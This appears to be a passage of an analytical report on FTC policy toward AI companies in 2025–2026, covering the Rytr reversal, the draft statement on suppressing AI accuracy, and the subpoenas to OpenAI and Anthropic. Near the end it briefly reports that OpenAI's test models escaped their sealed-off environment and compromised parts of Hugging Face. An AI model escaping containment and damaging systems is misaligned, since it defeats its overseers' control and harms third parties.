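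Khan's FTC was less careful with its internal files, according to Republicans in Congress. In 2023 Senator Ted Cruz and Representatives Jim Jordan and James Comer wrote to Khan that her agency had "in all likelihood improperly deleted records", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz, Reps. Jordan and Comer Send Bicameral Letter to the FTC*. Jordan's House Judiciary Committee had asked for documents about the FTC's proposed ban on non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival employer. Three months later the FTC told the committee it had deleted material likely to be relevant, including files of the official who led work on the rule. According to the committee, FTC staff said the deletions came before its request.

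On the evidence available, that complaint was stronger than the one about the blog posts. The FTC admitted deleting the files, and internal files, unlike the posts, do not usually have copies online. The agency's 2009 schedule classed rulemaking case files as permanent, and the Archives' halt on destroying mission records was still in effect in February 2022. But the letter did not prove a violation, because the same schedule did not cover background and working files. Whether the deletion broke the law therefore depended largely on what the official's files contained.

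In their Senate Commerce Committee letter, the three Republicans demanded to know the format and number of records in each deleted set, who had deleted them and why, and what the FTC had done to recover them. In their 2025 letters, Warren and García used the missing blog posts mainly to criticise Trump's treatment of the agency. Questions like the Republicans' would have done more to establish whether the FTC had broken the law.

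## Did the removals foretell weaker enforcement against AI companies?

Most critics of the removals cared more about enforcement than about keeping the posts available. Warren and García implied that an FTC willing to delete its advice to technology companies would also be lenient with them. One of the unnamed officials who spoke to Wired had suspected only that the agency would be lenient about data while it went after censorship.

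The general prediction of weaker enforcement has held up poorly. The FTC gave up one AI case on principle, but it kept bringing cases over false claims about AI, and in October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The official was more accurate about censorship than about data.

### The review of Khan's cases

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of 90 policy actions for federal agencies. *America's AI Action Plan*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, highlights two that concern the FTC. The agency was to check that investigations begun under Biden did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It was also to review its existing orders and try to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

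Reed Smith called these instructions suggestions, but noted that Ferguson's FTC had so far strictly followed the administration's recommendations. The commissioners later wrote that the plan "requires" the review. The instructions are much better evidence of a planned retreat than a removed blog post, because the White House openly said which cases it wanted the FTC to reconsider and why.

Five months later, on 22 December 2025, the FTC cancelled its consent order against Rytr, a small company. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, described the cancellation as the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

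### Rytr and the pencil makers

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant. One of its tools turned a little generic information from a subscriber into a detailed customer review that sounded genuine. According to the FTC's complaint, some subscribers had generated hundreds or even thousands of these reviews. Khan's FTC announced the case in September 2024 as one of five in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. That December the Commission's majority approved a settlement that banned Rytr from offering any AI service for writing reviews or testimonials. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, dissented.

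Rytr had not deceived anyone itself, so the FTC relied on a theory called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company violates Section 5 if it gives someone else the means to mislead the public. The agency also alleged that the tool was unfair, because it could produce large numbers of reviews without regard to their accuracy and had little or no legitimate use.

Ferguson answered that this theory would apply equally to anyone who makes pencils, typewriters or smartphones, since someone will use one to create a false advertisement. He warned that treating a tool as illegal because it could be used for fraud risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

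A year later his dissent became the agency's position. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Mark Meador concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. They accepted that a supplier can be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material, for selling an inherently deceptive product, or for supplying a customer it knows, or has reason to know, will break the law. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material, and the complaint acknowledged that customers could honestly use its tool to produce a first draft to edit. The complaint cited subscribers who had generated thousands of reviews, but did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone had used the reviews illegally, or even that anyone had published them.

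The unfairness charge failed for similar reasons. The commissioners found that the complaint did not adequately allege likely injury and that no evidence supported its claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use. They reasoned that if Rytr had broken no law, the order burdened innovation without protecting anyone.

The pencil comparison is weaker than it looks because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, could invent a customer's experience with a product. The commissioners cited its ability to produce "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly" as a sign of legitimate use, but false details are of no use to an honest customer. The complaint did have a gap, though. If Khan's staff had traced a batch of fake reviews from one heavy user to a shopping site, and shown that Rytr had reason to suspect it, Ferguson would have had a much harder time dismissing the case.

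Nobody in the proceeding had much reason to make that argument in 2025. The FTC must normally give a company thirty days to respond before changing an order, but Rytr consented to the change and waived that period. Trump had already fired the Democratic commissioners, and the vote was 2–0.

The decision narrowed the FTC's reach over companies that make AI tools. Reed Smith read it as a guide for any company fighting a means-and-instrumentalities charge. The decision also undercuts the broadest advice in "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", the post deleted four months earlier, in which staff told companies offering AI models to reduce the harm that other people might do with them. Companies that ignore that advice now have less reason to fear an FTC case.

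Deleting the posts did not cause the Rytr reversal. Ferguson had published his objections in a September 2024 dissent, almost six months before the FTC removed any posts, and the commissioners cited the Action Plan as the reason for the review without mentioning the agency's blogs. The dissent was a better predictor of the reversal than the removals were.

### Cases over false claims

Ferguson voted for another case in the same sweep, against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify past subscribers, and to stop making such claims without evidence. Unlike Rytr, DoNotPay had made the misleading statement itself, so the FTC's case didn't depend on what customers might do with the product.

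In the Rytr order, the commissioners promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive people about what their AI can do, and gave DoNotPay as their example. The FTC had issued the DoNotPay order on 17 January 2025, three days before Ferguson became chairman. He voted for it, which shows that he agreed with the case but not what he would do once he chose the cases himself.

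Sayyed (2026), writing to the FTC on behalf of TechFreedom, listed DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado as recent cases about AI performance, but the first three also began under Khan. Workado is better evidence. In April 2025, a month after the Business Blog lost its archive, Ferguson's FTC accused the company of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The FTC issued the final order, which requires Workado to have evidence for its accuracy claims, in August, the same month it deleted the first two Technology Blog posts.

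The agency also settled with FBA Machine, another target of the 2024 sweep, one week after the Action Plan came out. The FTC had accused the company of falsely claiming that AI would help customers earn money. Reed Smith noticed from the signature dates that the parties had been working on the settlement for months, so its timing doesn't show that the FTC was defying the plan.

The FTC also continued to target fake reviews. About half an hour after it announced the Rytr reversal, it said it had sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews, according to Reed Smith. In the FTC's announcement of the Rytr decision, Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the agency's priority as "fraud and tangible consumer harm". That priority gives the agency much more reason to sue a business that posts fake reviews than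 to sue the company whose software wrote them.

The 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots went beyond false advertising. In September, the same month it deleted the open-weights post, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and xAI, to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how they tested for harm before and after release, how they made money from users' engagement, and what they did with personal information from conversations. The orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but the questions suggest that the agency was still interested in chatbots and data. FTC staff had also recommended testing before and after release in the post the agency deleted in August.

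### Ideology as deception

As Alston & Bird explained, Trump signed an executive order on national AI policy on 11 December 2025 in response to a growing number of AI laws in Colorado, California and other states. The order directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

After another 2–0 vote, the FTC issued its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July 2026, with public comments due by 31 July. Inside Privacy (2026) noted how far the draft departed from the agency's earlier AI work, which had mostly dealt with exaggerated claims about what a product could do.

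According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC starts from the premise that developers market their AI systems as problem-solving tools and so represent, explicitly or implicitly, that the answers are the best the technology can reasonably produce. Consumers have come to trust those answers on health, money and relationships. The FTC cited one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI output without checking it. The FTC argues that a company misleads users if it deliberately steers the output towards an objective they did not ask for and would not expect. Its main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices.

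Errors caused by the limits of the technology, such as an invented court case, raise no problem under this theory unless the company has misrepresented how often they happen. A company can also lawfully steer its model if it tells people it is doing so. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

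The theory reaches state law because a company might alter its AI's outputs to avoid liability under that law. Suppose Colorado makes a developer responsible when its hiring software disadvantages one racial group, and the developer adjusts the rankings to prevent this. In the FTC's view, an employer who expected the software's best prediction of job performance has received something else. The developer could not use Colorado's law as a defense. The FTC also argues that if Colorado's law requires deception, federal law overrides it.

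Colorado was an awkward example because it had already repealed the rules at the centre of the dispute (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The FTC responded in the draft that the revised law raised similar concerns, because a developer might still be liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its product.

The FTC's own remedy is a bigger weakness in its case against the states. If a clear disclosure stops the adjusted rankings from being deceptive, the developer can comply with both Colorado's law and Section 5 by publishing one, so Colorado has not required anyone to deceive. Arnold & Porter suggest arguing instead that state laws obstruct the purpose of federal law by pushing companies into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is harder to win, and a court would have to accept it because a policy statement cannot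 cancel a state law.

### Objections to the accuracy statement

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) disputed the idea that developers start with an accurate model and then distort it. A language model first learns statistical patterns from text, which leaves it poorly suited to many useful tasks. Developers then train it further, often on people's judgments about which answers are better. Every such step involves choices about values, so there is no untouched version to go back to. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the FTC misunderstood how companies build these systems.

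The three groups also objected under the First Amendment. They imagined the FTC telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. They warned that a later Commission could apply the same power to a model's answers about vaccines or the climate. The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is strong when a company advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly slants it, and the groups accept that the FTC can police marketing claims. The reply is weak if the company never promised neutrality, because the FTC then has to infer a promise from how the whole industry sells its products.

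Civil rights and consumer groups objected for a different reason. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The FTC's Rite Aid case supports this, because the alleged bias was in false matches, and fixing it would have meant fewer errors. In other settings, reducing bias can lower accuracy, as with a loan model whose most accurate predictions still reject one group more often. The FTC's concern about undisclosed changes is reasonable in such cases, but it applies only to some models and some adjustments.

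It is unclear whether the statement ever became final. Coverage from July and August 2026 treats it as a proposal.

### An old argument with a new target

Atleson had made a similar argument about trust and steering three years earlier in "The Luring Test." He was worried about steering for money, while the 2026 draft is mainly about politics. But the draft's reasoning would also cover his air purifier example, since a user who asks for the best purifier has not asked for the one whose maker paid to have it recommended.

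The draft would give that principle more authority than a staff post could. The FTC removed a post and then proposed a broader version of its central idea, aimed at different targets. This is hard to explain if the FTC removed the post in March because it rejected what Atleson wrote, and is one more sign that it chose those posts by date.

The draft also fits the unnamed official's suspicion about censorship fairly well, because it extends the agency's concern with online platforms to AI. But the draft's direct cause was Trump's executive order, which the FTC would have had to respond to whether or not "The Luring Test" was still on its website.

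### The autumn 2026 investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A senior official said the probe was industry-wide and aimed to uncover dangers to consumers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The probe had begun that summer. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it began before OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sealed-off test environment and compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face.

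On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena the government uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. A spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A source told Curi that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

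The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering an ordinary deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told customers about safety with their internal records. An unfairness case would be more ambitious. The Rytr decision would not necessarily block one, because it concerned customers misusing a tool, whereas at Hugging Face the developer's model did the damage while the developer was testing it. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers, which is not obvious when the immediate victim is another AI company.

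The investigation contradicts critics' expectation that the FTC would leave the large AI companies alone, but the agency could close it without bringing a case. Nor does it show that Ferguson now shares Khan's view of the industry. Walker reported that Ferguson had recently accused AI companies of frightening the public to get regulations that would keep smaller competitors out. Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must report and fix safety incidents immediately. A run of alarming incidents and a change of mood in the White House explain the probe far better than the FTC's changes to its blogs in 2025.

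The demands for testimony went out on 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that an FTC spokesperson confirmed Anthropic executives had received them and said people at other AI companies had too. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models. Curi thought the focus on Anthropic appeared to support the first warning. But OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena, and the FTC would not name the other people it wanted to question, so Anthropic may have had more publicity than its competitors but not more scrutiny.
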